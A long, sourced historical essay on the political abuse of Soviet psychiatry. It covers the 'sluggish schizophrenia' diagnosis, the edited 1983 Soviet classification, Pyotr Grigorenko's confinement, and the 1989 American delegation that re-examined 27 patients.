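- "paranoial" behaviour, which meant pursuing a "just" cause, writing endless complaints, pedantically filing one's letters and keeping an intensive diary;
- "metaphysical intoxication", which a doctor could find in anyone who seemed to him too interested in philosophy or modernist art;
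- a change in personality, such as eccentric or inconsistent behaviour and unusual emotions.

Suppose an engineer discovers that the managers of her factory falsify its safety reports. She writes to the director, then to the ministry, then to a newspaper, and her complaints become endless because nobody settles the first one. She keeps copies of her letters because an official once denied receiving one, and she notes every telephone call in a diary. Her doctor can tick off each item of the paranoial sign. Zharikov and Liebermann put the word "just" in quotation marks, so he does not have to visit the factory to find out whether her cause is just.

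The other signs are easy to find. She has dropped out of her choir and sees less of her friends, so the doctor can write down an overvalued idea. Her husband says she used to be more cheerful, which suggests a change in personality. The change was gradual, which fits a slow course. If she gives up for a year and then starts again, that also fits, because the 1983 manual allowed episodic symptoms. She could avoid the diagnosis by writing one letter and accepting the answer.

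Psychiatrists in other countries also see patients who pursue a grievance beyond all reason, and Schacht grants that the paranoial description comes close to this. But the Soviet authorities treated disagreement as both a crime and an illness, and their opponents had chosen peaceful protest, which largely meant writing letters of complaint. To tell a dissident from such a patient, a doctor had to ask what the person believed and whether it made sense. In the 1970s the West German psychiatrist Walter von Baeyer did this for Pyotr Grigorenko, a dissident general whose "reformist ideas" Soviet doctors had called pathological. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* recounts his conclusion that Grigorenko's views were not "absurd, bizarre, or egocentric", while a paranoid schizophrenic delusion would have been. The engineer's beliefs would also pass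 this test, unless she had imagined the problems in her safety reports.

### The Moscow school and second opinions

Until 1950 Snezhnevsky was a little-known researcher and administrator. That year the authorities put him in charge of purging the leading psychiatric research institutes, including the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, the country's centre for forensic psychiatry. The Communist Party had begun to require medicine to follow Ivan Pavlov's theory of conditional reflexes. In October 1951 psychiatrists met to denounce colleagues who relied on Western ideas, and Snezhnevsky gave the main address. Many of the most prominent researchers and professors lost their posts. Speakers also attacked Sukhareva, whose scheme Snezhnevsky later promoted, and made her confess her errors in public, though her career survived.

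By 1952, Zajicek writes, Snezhnevsky held key teaching and administrative posts, controlled research funding and edited the country's only psychiatric journal, where he published only strict followers of Pavlov. After Stalin's death in 1953, a government commission accused the editors of rejecting good papers that did not match their views and publishing only their own and their staff's work. Snezhnevsky kept his position by abandoning the Pavlovians. Within a few years the journal had nearly stopped printing their research, and he was presenting himself as a moderniser who had brought the new drugs to Soviet patients.

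From the mid-1960s nobody seriously challenged Snezhnevsky. He ran the journal for two decades, and the big universities taught from his books. His pupil Georgy Morozov directed the Serbsky Institute and said that he had oversight and control of every diagnosis in the Soviet Union. Another pupil, Eduard Babaian, had a senior post at the Health Ministry and represented the country on expert committees of the World Health Organization (WHO). Snezhnevsky's school never had a complete monopoly, however. A 1959 survey for the WHO listed two Soviet classifications of schizophrenia by other psychiatrists, and many Soviet authors still cited a third classification in the 1970s.

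A second opinion is useful only if the second doctor might disagree with the first. Leonid Plyushch, a Ukrainian mathematician and dissident, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked to be examined in hospital, with objective tests and a psychiatrist whom he or his wife trusted. Instead, a second commission led by Snezhnevsky came to see him in prison, and it included a psychiatrist who had already questioned him. When Plyushch asked about objective evidence, Snezhnevsky told him that brain-wave recordings, psychological tests and biochemistry proved nothing. He was probably right, since no laboratory test could settle the diagnosis. The decision therefore depended on the judgment of psychiatrists, and those allowed to judge had learned the diagnosis from Snezhnevsky or his pupils.

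Alexander Voloshanovich, Marina Voikhanskaya, Semion Gluzman and Anatoly Koriagin all questioned or opposed political diagnoses. The authorities punished doctors who did so openly with dismissal, expulsion from the country or prison. Schacht attaches even more importance to doctors' ordinary training. Psychiatrists who had learned about sluggish schizophrenia from lectures, textbooks and the main journal could recognise it in a patient without any threat from the KGB.

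### The WHO pilot study

The WHO's International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, which began in 1967, gave a first outside view of how psychiatrists in Moscow made diagnoses. It had nine centres, each in a different country, including London, Washington, Aarhus, Prague, Moscow, Agra in India and Ibadan in Nigeria. *WHO International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia* (Sartorius, Shapiro and colleagues, 1972) reports that the centres examined 1,202 patients and collected over two million items of information. The organisers asked whether such a study was feasible and whether similar types of schizophrenia occurred everywhere, and they answered yes to both.

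They also compared the psychiatrists' diagnoses with those of a computer program, CATEGO, which applied the same rules to patients at every centre. In seven of the nine centres, the patients psychiatrists diagnosed with schizophrenia closely resembled one another. Psychiatrists in Washington and Moscow used the diagnosis for a wider range of people, but all nine centres agreed about a core group of patients.

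This result only partly supports the critics of Soviet diagnosis. Moscow's concept of schizophrenia was unusually broad, but so was Washington's, so breadth alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union put dissidents in hospital. The charts at Ionia suggest that a broad concept did harm in the United States too. The study compared how doctors labelled patients, so it could not show whether a Moscow psychiatrist would diagnose schizophrenia in a healthy person committed to a cause.

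Unlike every other centre, the Moscow centre classified patients in its own terminology, according to a 1973 WHO report. One of its categories was sluggish schizophrenia, which the researchers counted as latent schizophrenia because no other category fit better.

### The edited classification

When foreigners challenged them, Soviet psychiatrists said that sluggish schizophrenia was just another name for latent schizophrenia, which appears in the WHO's International Classification of Diseases. Schacht tested the claim by comparing three versions of the chapter on mental disorders in the ninth revision. The WHO issued the English and Russian texts in 1977, and they agree on latent schizophrenia. The Soviet Health Ministry published its own Russian edition in 1983.

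| Code 295.5 | WHO texts, 1977 | Soviet edition, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Latent | Latent, sluggish, mildly progressive |
| Advice to doctors | Not recommended for general use, as no generally acceptable description exists | None |
| Note that the patient has never shown definite signs of schizophrenia | Included | Left out |
| Added description | None | Neurosis-like, psychopathy-like and paranoial disorders, lasting or episodic |
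| Numbered subtypes | None | Four for sluggish schizophrenia, one for latent |

The subtypes undermine the Soviet claim that the two names meant the same thing, because latent schizophrenia had its own number. The editors also added "paranoial", a term that Voloshanovich, by then in the West, said nobody outside the Soviet Union recognised. Yet they assured readers in the preface that the section on schizophrenia had not changed substantially.

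Of the 37 contributors, 20 came from the Serbsky Institute or what was in effect a branch of it, and eight came from the institute that Snezhnevsky directed. Their edition removed another way of getting a second opinion. A provincial doctor who doubted the diagnosis might have checked the international standard. But he probably read no English and could rarely get foreign publications, so he would have opened the Soviet edition and found sluggish schizophrenia there, with what looked like the WHO's approval.

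Schacht cannot prove that the editors meant to deceive anyone, and the Russian archives that might settle the question are closed. Countries did adapt the classification to local terms, which the WHO did not forbid. She still thinks the change was at least partly deliberate, because it came when Soviet psychiatry was under heavy foreign criticism and the people who made it were themselves accused. The sentence in the preface is the hardest part to explain as routine editing.

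### Merskey and Shafran against Smulevich

Western psychiatrists had argued about the concept since at least 1974, when John Wing, a British expert on schizophrenia, wrote about Soviet psychiatry in the *British Medical Journal*. He said he would call most such cases personality disorders and would make no diagnosis in people whose only peculiarity was an elaborate alternative to Marxism. Morozov answered that Soviet and Western scientists had much the same concept of schizophrenia.

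In *Political Hazards in the Diagnosis of ‘Sluggish Schizophrenia’*, Merskey and Shafran (1986) reviewed Soviet journal articles from 1980 to 1984. They argued that the concept of sluggish schizophrenia was virtually confined to the Soviet Union and some other East European countries, and that it might contribute to the misdiagnosis of democrats as psychiatric patients. Several of the articles linked sluggish schizophrenia to hypomania, a state of raised mood and unusual energy. A doctor who knew this literature might well see hypomania in a campaigner who wrote letters late into the night.

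Smulevich replied in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* with *Slowly Progressive Schizophrenia* (1989). He thought the condition was a clinical reality rather than a myth, and cited a long line of foreign work. This included Bleuler and Kronfeld, two American categories of the 1940s (Gregory Zilboorg's "ambulatory schizophrenia" and Paul Hoch and Phillip Polatin's "pseudoneurotic schizophrenia"), and later research on heredity. His critics, who had translated his article, added *Comments on 'Slowly Progressive Schizophrenia' by A. B. Smulevitch* (Shafran, Merskey and Zoubok, 1989). They kept their comments short because they expected readers to see most of the problems for themselves.

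Smulevich's historical case was stronger than that reply suggests. The American diagnostic manual of 1968 included a latent type of schizophrenia, which covered pseudoneurotic and borderline cases. Psychiatrists are also still interested in early signs. While preparing the manual's 2013 edition, they debated a "psychosis risk syndrome" that required modest psychotic-like symptoms and significant distress, and in the end listed a version of it only as a condition for further study. The engineer with her letters would not have qualified, however, because she had no psychotic-like symptoms, and any distress she felt was about the factory.

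He was also right that doctors did not reserve the diagnosis for politics. The Soviet articles that Merskey and Shafran cite cover topics such as hypochondria, depression and patients' ability to work. In 1989 Smulevich told the American delegation that 38.1 per cent of all people with schizophrenia had the sluggish form. The Soviet Union had had more than 300,000 psychiatric beds since the mid-1970s, so the thousands of dissenters whom van Voren counts must have been only a small part of a very large group. Most of the others presumably had some real complaint, although a doctor in another country might have called it neurosis.

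But a category that describes many ill people can still include healthy ones. Smulevich uses foreign parallels to answer the charge that the concept was peculiar to the Soviet Union, but they don't address the charge about democrats. Routine use also made political cases harder to spot, because a doctor who diagnosed a dissident was giving the same diagnosis he regularly gave anxious and listless patients.

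Van Voren reports that Smulevich then told the Americans that every dissident could receive the diagnosis. When they discussed one alleged victim, Smulevich said that the man's life had become unbalanced because he had "fought for freedom and even wrote books about freedom" while neglecting everything else, but he did not say that the man was wrong about freedom. By that standard, people devoted to other pursuits, such as a single line of research, might also have qualified for the diagnosis.

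On 15 April 2021 the World Psychiatric Association, the international federation of psychiatric societies, congratulated Smulevich on his 90th birthday. It thanked him for his "long-standing contribution to the world of psychiatry" and described his work as highly regarded in Russia and around the world. The association had condemned the political abuse of Soviet psychiatry in 1977. Van Voren objected in print in summer 2021, calling the abuse one of the worst violations of medical ethics, alongside the Nazi euthanasia programme. He also noted that most online biographies of Smulevich omit his work on sluggish schizophrenia and what he did in the Soviet period. *The Evolution of Approaches to Schizophrenia Diagnostics*, a review by Russian psychiatrists, discusses Snezhnevsky's concept alongside those of Kraepelin and Bleuler. When Schacht checked in 2021, the Russian psychiatric society's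 website still offered the 1983 edition.

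## Pyotr Grigorenko and the route from arrest to hospital

Soviet authorities usually needed an arrest, a commission of experts and a court order, as well as a diagnosis, to keep a dissenter in a locked ward for years. The unusually well-documented case of General Pyotr Grigorenko shows how they moved from one step to the next. In 1969 a commission of psychiatrists examined him and found him sane, and three months later a second commission examined him and found him ill.

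Grigorenko grew up in a Ukrainian village, rose to major-general and headed the cybernetics department of a Moscow military academy. At a party conference in 1961, he called for a return to Lenin's principles. *General Grigorenko and his Friends* (1970), in the *Chronicle of Current Events*, recounts that the party reprimanded him and the army posted him to the Far East. Dissidents typed the *Chronicle* and passed it from hand to hand, so its account favored him, but it was careful with dates and names. Grigorenko kept protesting, founded a secret group to revive Leninism and circulated leaflets. The KGB arrested him in February 1964.

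### The first commitment

The usual route began with a political charge. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Article 70 of the Russian criminal code, which punished "anti-Soviet agitation". An investigator who doubted the accused person's sanity, or said he did, could then order a psychiatric examination. In political cases, the examination often took place at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow.

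Grigorenko arrived there on 12 March 1964. When he read the order, he asked his investigator whether he had "found a way out of your dilemma". Grigorenko believed the investigation had turned up too little for a trial, and he used the same reasoning to predict what would happen to the other men on his ward. His account, *Grigorenko on the SPH, December 1969*, says the doctors declared him and two others insane, and that all three had given the investigators nothing to work with. The one man he thought really ill went to a labour camp. Grigorenko had no medical training and may have misjudged some of the men.

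Grigorenko's story about Yury Grimm is harder to explain as a layman's mistake. Grimm, a crane driver, had handed out leaflets with a caricature of Khrushchev. His investigator and his doctor both urged him to recant, and the doctor told him he would otherwise spend his life among lunatics. Grimm recanted and got three years in a strict-regime camp. If Grigorenko's account is accurate, Grimm's diagnosis depended on whether he recanted.

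Grigorenko also says he saw Daniil Lunts, who ran the institute's political department, arrive for work in the uniform of a KGB colonel. But the secret police may not have needed to give doctors orders. Alexander Yesenin-Volpin, a mathematician whom the authorities confined five times, testified that he thought a telephone call with a recommendation was enough. The US Senate Committee on the Judiciary published his testimony as *Abuse of Psychiatry for Political Repression in the Soviet Union* (1972).

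The commission that examined Grigorenko in 1964 included Lunts and Andrei Snezhnevsky. It diagnosed a paranoid development of the personality, with early hardening of the arteries of the brain, in a report that the Iofe Center's list *Grigorenko Petr Grigorievich* dates to 17 April. Lunts later said Grigorenko's main symptoms were "reformist ideas" and an inflated opinion of himself. A narrower definition of sluggish schizophrenia would not have protected Grigorenko, because the commission did not diagnose him with it.

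They also found him non-responsible, meaning too ill to answer for his acts. The rule of non-responsibility is humane in itself. Grigorenko credited earlier Russian psychiatrists, including the Serbsky for whom the institute was named, with winning treatment instead of punishment for ill offenders. He even saw some merit in the idea of special psychiatric hospitals, the maximum-security hospitals run by the Ministry of Internal Affairs.

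The government did not apply the rule consistently. While Grigorenko was in the special hospital in Leningrad, the government demoted him from general to private and took away his pension. He pointed out that if he was ill, nobody could lawfully demote him, and if he was sane, he should have a trial. He left the hospital in 1965, after Khrushchev had fallen from power. The doctors recorded a remission, and he found work as a porter.

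### Two commissions in 1969

By 1968 Grigorenko had given up secret organisations and was protesting openly, often on behalf of the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported to Central Asia. Two thousand Tatars asked him to speak for the defence at the trial of ten activists in Tashkent. On 2 May 1969 a caller told him the trial was about to begin. He flew there, learned that the court had not fixed a date, and was about to fly home when the KGB arrested him. He was charged with circulating deliberate falsehoods that defamed the Soviet system. Investigators asked witnesses whether he had given them such material and whether they had noticed any signs of mental derangement, so they were preparing for both a trial and a diagnosis.

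At this stage an accused person could complain to the procurators, who prosecuted crimes and also supervised the legality of investigations. Grigorenko demanded his release or the transfer of the case to Moscow, where he lived and had written the documents. A deputy procurator refused, saying that most of the witnesses lived in Tashkent, but more than eighty of the 106 lived in Moscow, according to the Chronicle of Current Events in *The fate of Pyotr Grigorenko, June 1970* (1970). Grigorenko sent fifteen complaints to the two senior procurators and says that neither replied. He went on hunger strike for two weeks, during which guards beat and force-fed him.

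In August the investigators referred Grigorenko to a commission of local psychiatrists. He asked for three doctors of his own choice to join it, and they refused. The commission, under Professor Fyodor Detengof, nevertheless found him of sound mind. It judged that his activity was purposeful and concerned real events, and that he had not been ill in 1964 either. Detengof's pupil Refat Shakir-Aliev stresses in his tribute, *Memories of my Teacher*, how decisively the commission rejected the earlier diagnosis.

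This should have led to an ordinary trial. Instead, guards flew Grigorenko to Moscow in October for a second examination at the Serbsky Institute. He compared the two examinations in a diary he smuggled out of prison, which the Chronicle of Current Events condensed as *Grigorenko's prison diary, February 1970* (1970). In Tashkent, four doctors had questioned and examined him for about three hours and argued with one another over their findings. The Moscow commission saw him for twenty minutes on 19 November. Georgy Morozov, the institute's director, asked nearly all the questions, and Lunts was so lost in thought that he needed them repeated.

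The Serbsky doctors kept Grigorenko under observation for four weeks, which is normally better than an outpatient visit. By his account, however, he spent the first eight days in solitary confinement, with no examination except one attempted conversation. He broke it off because the doctor would not let him write down his own answers. He had insisted on writing them himself because of an exchange in 1964, when a doctor asked what a man on 800 roubles a month could possibly lack. He replied, "You won't understand. I couldn't breathe", and she eagerly wrote it down, in his view as proof of madness.

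Later he talked to Lunts and took some psychological tests. One was simple arithmetic, though Grigorenko had headed a cybernetics department. The commission again diagnosed a paranoid development of the personality, and nobody told him the result.

### A trial without the accused

The case returned to Tashkent in February 1970. The court did not let Grigorenko attend and refused to let his lawyer, Sophia Kalistratova, or his wife visit him. His wife could represent him, but had only a few hours to read 6,000 pages of documents. Kalistratova asked for a third commission because the first two contradicted each other, but the court refused.

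Detengof then told the court that he had been wrong and that Grigorenko was ill, although he had not observed him since August. *The trial of P.G. Grigorenko, February 1970* (Chronicle of Current Events, 1970) gives no reason for his change of mind. Kalistratova asked to question at least one of Detengof's colleagues from the Tashkent commission, and the court again refused. The finding of illness was final, even though Grigorenko had been examined again after he was found sane.

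The finding also took away Grigorenko's main defence. Circulating deliberate falsehoods was an offence only if the accused knew they were false, and Grigorenko maintained that everything he had signed was true. Yesenin-Volpin explained that once the experts had found someone non-responsible, the court no longer considered what he had intended or believed and only had to establish that his statements were false. Judges treated any departure from the official view as obviously false.

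On 27 February the court ruled that Grigorenko had been of unsound mind when he committed crimes including agitation under Article 70, a charge the investigators had added at the end. It exempted him from punishment and sent him to a special psychiatric hospital until he recovered. A sentence for agitation could have been up to seven years in a camp followed by exile, whereas the hospital order had no time limit.

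Kalistratova appealed to the Uzbek Supreme Court without success. In May the physicist Andrei Sakharov and three other scientists complained to the Procurator-General, the country's senior prosecutor. They pointed out that the court had examined only three of some 300 documents that investigators had called criminal, and that only five of the 106 witnesses had appeared. Their complaint also failed, and by June Grigorenko was in the special hospital at Chernyakhovsk, near the Baltic coast.

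### How a patient recovered

There Grigorenko shared a locked six-square-metre cell with a constantly delirious man who had stabbed his wife to death. The staff took away Grigorenko's pencil and paper. Early in June, two men in plain clothes, who did not give their names, suggested that he renounce his beliefs. He refused to speak to them, and afterwards the staff made him exercise with a group of aggressive patients.

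A medical commission was supposed to review each patient at least every six months, and a court could end the treatment if the commission found that he had recovered. Yesenin-Volpin told the senators that political patients usually had to agree that the authorities had been right to confine them, admit that their views had been wrong and promise to conform. Grigorenko would not do this, and in July 1972 a commission found no "improvement in his health".

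Psychiatrists call a patient's failure to accept that he is ill "lack of insight", and they treat it as a further sign of illness. The idea has a sound basis, because a manic patient may insist that she has never felt better, and it is a good sign if she later sees that she was ill. But her doctor can also check whether she is sleeping. In Grigorenko's case, his beliefs were the main symptom, so a commission could check little except whether he still held them.

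Whether Grigorenko said he was well or said he had been ill, his answer would have supported the diagnosis. The doctors would have taken the first as a lack of insight and the second as confirmation that they were right. But a denial can be evidence of illness only if an admission would be evidence of health. Suppose a doctor thinks a man is 60 per cent likely to be ill, and would raise this to 80 per cent whether the man admits it or denies it. The doctor should have said 80 per cent before asking, because he learns nothing from the reply.

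Morozov's questions in November 1969 followed this pattern. After his release in 1965, Grigorenko had accepted that his earlier actions were mistaken, and for some time he wrote nothing for circulation. Morozov took this as proof that psychiatry had made him normal and that his new protests were a relapse. Grigorenko answered that his mistakes had been political, that he had begun to see them before his arrest, and that heavy work as a loader had kept him quiet. He had once wanted a revolution but now wanted the state to obey its own laws. One member of the commission told him that the two aims were essentially the same.

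Other kinds of behaviour were no safer:

- **Insisting on one's rights.** Yesenin-Volpin did so during an examination in 1959, and the psychiatrist recorded a symptom of paranoid schizophrenia.
- **Refusing to answer.** Doctors could write down "difficulty in establishing contact".
- **Criticising the hospital.** Vladimir Borisov compared his to a concentration camp. His doctors diagnosed "an incorrect interpretation of his surroundings", according to evidence in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union* (1984).
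- **Complaining.** Pyotr Lysak, an engineer whom Grigorenko met in Leningrad, wrote complaints every day. The staff put them in his file and used them to justify more treatment.

Lysak had already spent seven years in the hospital. Grigorenko thought Lysak was there for defending some expelled students, while Yesenin-Volpin says that Lysak had asked a lecturer why the Soviet Union jammed foreign radio broadcasts. In Yesenin-Volpin's version, Lysak kept telling his psychiatrists about the jamming, and they repeatedly injected him. The Soviet Union did jam foreign broadcasts, and a doctor who treated what Lysak said as a claim could have confirmed it with a radio.

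Grigorenko once lost patience and said that Lysak's reasoning made him doubt Lysak's sanity. Lysak replied by asking whether anyone could spend seven years there and stay normal. If a sane patient did become ill, his doctors could have taken the illness as confirmation of the original diagnosis.

The drugs could have a similar effect. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Psychiatry*, the KGB arrested the mathematician Leonid Plyushch in 1972. A court later sent him to the special hospital in Dnipropetrovsk, where doctors gave him insulin and large doses of haloperidol, a drug for psychosis. He said afterwards that he lost interest in reading and politics and felt his mind deteriorate. Haloperidol can make people slow and listless, and Soviet doctors regarded a lack of drive or feeling as a symptom of schizophrenia. A doctor who saw him only under treatment would have had trouble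 telling the drug's effects from symptoms of illness.

Staff openly used some drugs as punishment. Most of the former patients who described their confinement said that staff injected sulfazin, which causes a raging fever, after breaches of discipline. In September 1976, months after Plyushch had reached the West, Soviet officials called his account and those of other former patients "dirty fabrications", in a document that the Bukovsky Archive reproduces in *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017).

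Protest from outside sometimes worked. In 1968, 95 Soviet mathematicians and other scientists signed a letter on behalf of Yesenin-Volpin, and he left hospital within about two months. The authorities then dismissed or demoted some of the signatories. Yesenin-Volpin said in 1972 that protests had freed several people from ordinary hospitals but had not yet freed anyone from a special one. An individual doctor could also help. Grigorenko knew a young man whose honest doctor got a false diagnosis annulled, but it took six years because the doctors who had made the diagnosis had to agree. Grigorenko concluded that "a system in which the only hope is someone's honesty is absolutely worthless".

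### Second opinions and their price

In 1971 Semyon Gluzman, a psychiatrist in Kyiv who had just finished his training, wrote his own assessment of Grigorenko. Gluzman could not visit him, so he worked from the general's file, as Robert van Voren told Psychiatric News. He concluded that the authorities had put Grigorenko in hospital for political reasons, without medical justification. The KGB arrested Gluzman, and in October 1972 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and three in internal exile for anti-Soviet agitation, according to *Semyon Gluzman and the Unraveling of Soviet Psychiatry*.

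The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had meanwhile sent the official psychiatric reports on Grigorenko and five others to the West. Catalogue entries at the OSA Archivum, including *AS 560. Forensic Psychiatric Report on Petr Grigorenko* (1969), show that a 1971 French edition of his material included both the Tashkent and the Moscow findings. Bukovsky accepted that foreign psychiatrists could not diagnose anyone from a distance, and asked them only whether the reports contained enough evidence to justify isolating these people from society.

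More than forty psychiatrists replied in a letter to *The Times* in September 1971. They found that Grigorenko and three of the others appeared to have no symptoms that called for treatment. The other two had apparently had some mental illness years earlier, but the psychiatrists thought even this could not justify keeping them in prison conditions. Because the psychiatrists acknowledged these two histories, it is harder to dismiss them as people who would have cleared any dissident. In January 1972 a Soviet court sentenced Bukovsky to seven years of imprisonment and five of exile, mainly for describing the abuse of psychiatry to an American television reporter.

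Bukovsky and Gluzman met in a labour camp and wrote *A Manual on Psychiatry for Dissenters* there. It explains the law and the diagnoses, and advises readers to seem as ordinary as possible during an examination, for instance by not showing an interest in philosophy. Grigorenko had worked out part of this on his own. When guards at a Moscow airport told him to climb into a cramped metal cage in a prison van, he refused at first, then obeyed because a scene might have helped the doctors call him unbalanced. But a sane person who followed the manual's advice had to hide his views to prove his sanity, and Grigorenko could hardly do that after signing dozens of protests.

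Unlike Gluzman, Anatoly Koryagin, a psychiatrist from Kharkiv, could examine people in person. He worked with a dissident commission that investigated the political use of psychiatry, and saw people who had left hospital or feared they would soon be sent there. If the authorities later committed one of them, a qualified doctor had recently examined that person. In 1980 he found Alexei Nikitin, a labour activist from the Donetsk coalfield, mentally healthy. The authorities put Nikitin back in hospital anyway, and in 1981 a court sentenced Koryagin to seven years in a camp and five in exile.

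Grigorenko spent almost four years in special hospitals before the authorities moved him to an ordinary one, and they released him in 1974. When they let him visit the United States in 1977, he asked the American psychiatrist Walter Reich for a second opinion. He wanted to clear his name and attract enough attention that nobody would confine him again, according to TIME's *Diagnosis*. The Soviet government took away his citizenship, so he never went back. In 1979 the American team, which included Alan Stone, then president of the American Psychiatric Association, reported no evidence of past or present mental illness.

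The Tashkent finding is harder to explain away than the American one, because Detengof's commission examined Grigorenko only three months before Morozov's did and with much the same records. A defender of the Serbsky Institute could say that the Americans had seen a patient in remission. Yesenin-Volpin's doctors had used that word when they released him, although they considered his illness incurable in theory. Grigorenko died in New York in 1987. In 1991 a commission of psychiatrists from across the Soviet Union, led by Modest Kabanov, spent six months studying his files and reversed the diagnosis. Another posthumous commission confirmed in 1992 that his treatment had been groundless.

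### How many people

Nobody knows how many others were sent from arrest to a psychiatric hospital. Van Voren's estimate of about a third of political prisoners can only rest on cases that became known, and the case of someone with friends in Moscow or Kyiv was more likely to become known than that of a provincial worker who annoyed a local official. The fraction also depends on who counts as a political prisoner. The KGB told its East German counterparts that half of those arrested were mentally ill, which makes a third believable, but some of the people it called ill may not have gone to hospital.

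The other common figure, at least 20,000 people, goes back to the Russian archivist Anatoly Prokopenko, whose own figure was about 20,000. He used Communist Party archives and the records of three special hospitals, which are better evidence than a list of famous cases. But three hospitals' records are not enough by themselves to establish a national total, and anyone reading an old file has to decide whether the patient was healthy, ill, or both ill and disliked by the police.

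The two estimates measure different things. Even if half of the 124 people arrested for anti-Soviet propaganda and slander in 1973 had gone to hospital, and as many had gone every year for thirty years, the total would be under 2,000. Most of Prokopenko's 20,000 must therefore have reached hospital in other ways, for example after trying to cross the border or on a local psychiatrist's order without trial. Few of them can have left as full a record as Grigorenko did.

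## The American re-examination of 1989

The American psychiatrists who found no mental illness in Grigorenko in 1979 examined him about five years after his release. In 1989 another American team examined people whom Soviet psychiatrists had only recently released or were still treating. Soviet officials had long refused such visits, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the country since 1985, wanted better relations with the West, and his Foreign Ministry found psychiatric abuse embarrassing. The political scientist Peter Reddaway travelled with the delegation and described the visit to a US commission that July. The leaders of Soviet psychiatry accepted the visit only because the Kremlin forced them to, according to *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (Reddaway, 1989).

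The visit resembled an experiment testing two conflicting claims. Soviet psychiatrists said the people in question were ill, and human-rights groups said many of them were healthy. If the psychiatrists were right, outside examiners should have found serious illness in nearly all of them.

### Names, interviews and sudden recoveries

The Americans took the names of their cases from lists of varying quality from Amnesty International, the State Department, the National Academy of Sciences and the International Association on the Political Use of Psychiatry, a campaign group based in Amsterdam. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* reports that the American delegates meant to use only cases they had verified, but the State Department pressed them to include others. The department's list included a man who had emigrated and a man who had died.

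The dead man, Mikhail Ivankov, had been a sailor on a Soviet ship that the Taiwanese captured in 1954. He applied for asylum in the United States, then changed his mind and went home to his family. The authorities arrested him as soon as he arrived and kept him in psychiatric hospitals for more than thirty years because he had witnessed an incident that the Soviet government denied.

Psychiatric News' *Historic Visit Documented Abuses, Led to Psychiatric System Reform* (2010) describes how the examinations worked. Darrel Regier and Samuel Keith, of the US National Institute of Mental Health, designed a standard assessment so that the examiners would judge every patient in the same way. A research psychiatrist led each of the three teams, which also had a Russian-speaking psychiatrist, a forensic specialist and two interpreters. The teams saw former patients in a hotel room and current patients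 in one Moscow hospital. They videotaped the interviews, so a colleague who doubted a finding could watch the recording. They also collected urine samples, read the medical records and spoke to relatives where they could. The National Library of Medicine, which keeps the delegation's papers, adds that they sometimes interviewed friends and the psychiatrists treating the patient. By contrast, the commission at the Serbsky Institute had questioned Grigorenko for twenty minutes in 1969.

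Psychiatric News says that the authorities did not interfere with the interviews, but the delegates were less satisfied at the time. Loren Roth, their leading psychiatrist, told reporters in Moscow that the records had come very late and were not always complete. He also said that Soviet officials had discouraged a few patients from talking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Mainly Cooperative in Probe of Mental Hospitals, U.S. Team Says*.

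*Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* (1990) explains that the delegation also toured four hospitals, which it had named only a week before it arrived. At the special hospitals in Kazan and Chernyakhovsk, where Grigorenko had shared a cell, patients said that staff had threatened to punish them if they criticised the hospital. Two young psychiatrists came to the delegation's hotel in Kazan to describe what the hospital had concealed, and the hospital's deputy director threw them out. These obstacles made abuse harder to find, so they cannot explain why the Americans found healthy people.

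Between the Americans' request and the end of their visit, the authorities released 17 of the patients on the list. Regier called this "the most miraculous recovery from mental illness ever visited upon a country". Some people with schizophrenia improve within a few months, but 17 of them are unlikely to have all done so just as foreign psychiatrists asked to see them.

### Twenty-seven patients

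The teams interviewed 27 people. Soviet doctors had diagnosed 24 of them with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, as Regier told a congressional hearing that the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* covered. The Americans came to these conclusions:

| American finding | Still in hospital | Recently released |
|---|---|---|
| No mental disorder | 5 | 9 |
| Mild symptoms | None reported | 3 |
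| Severe psychotic disorder | 9 | 0 |
| Finding not reported | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 12 |

The examiners found no sign of mental disorder, past or present, in the nine former patients. The other three had symptoms that would not normally lead to involuntary treatment in the West. The American diagnoses of the nine psychotic patients broadly matched the Soviet ones. The Americans therefore confirmed nine of the 24 Soviet diagnoses of psychosis and rejected at least 14.

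The delegation published its full report as a supplement to the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, and other accounts give slightly different numbers, mostly because the list of patients shrank in stages. The Americans first asked to see 37 people in hospital. They removed four names, because one man had died, one had emigrated, one had gone to an ordinary prison, and there was too little information about the fourth. Of the remaining 33, 17 were released, which left 16. The delegation interviewed 15 of them in hospital. The sixteenth had probably refused, since Roth mentioned a few refusals.

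Sources also disagree on how many healthy patients were still in hospital. Human Rights Watch counts six, adding to the other five Anatoly Ilchenko, a Ukrainian whom doctors had diagnosed with schizophrenia after a period of intense political activity. Psychiatric News includes a patient with this history among the five, and Reddaway, who was there, also counted five.

Accounts also differ on how the 12 former patients got onto the list. Psychiatric News describes them as people who had left hospital in the previous two years and lists them separately from the 33. Regier said the team had found and interviewed most of the 17 who had just left. The team interviewed only 12 former patients, so both accounts can be right only if most of them were among the 17.

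The delegation also asked why each person had been in hospital. It concluded that 11 of the 12 former patients had been there for essentially political reasons, such as handing out banned literature, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says*. Those 11 must have included at least two of the three with mild symptoms, so a person could have a real symptom and still be confined for his politics.

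### What a list of suspected victims can show

The Americans chose 27 people because somebody already suspected abuse, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often Soviet psychiatrists misdiagnosed patients in general. According to the State Statistics Committee, the official register of people under psychiatric supervision had 10.4 million names in 1988, nearly twice as many as the Health Ministry's chief psychiatrist had claimed. The delegation also could not say how many dissenters unknown to campaigners remained in hospitals.

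The list was short, but it refuted Soviet officials, who had said for years that they did not put healthy people in hospital for their views. One proven case would have been enough, and the delegation found several, using the same procedure each time.

Human Rights Watch says that most of the nine psychotic patients came from the State Department's list, which included unverified names. Campaigners were evidently right about many of their cases, but being on a list did not prove that a person was mentally healthy.

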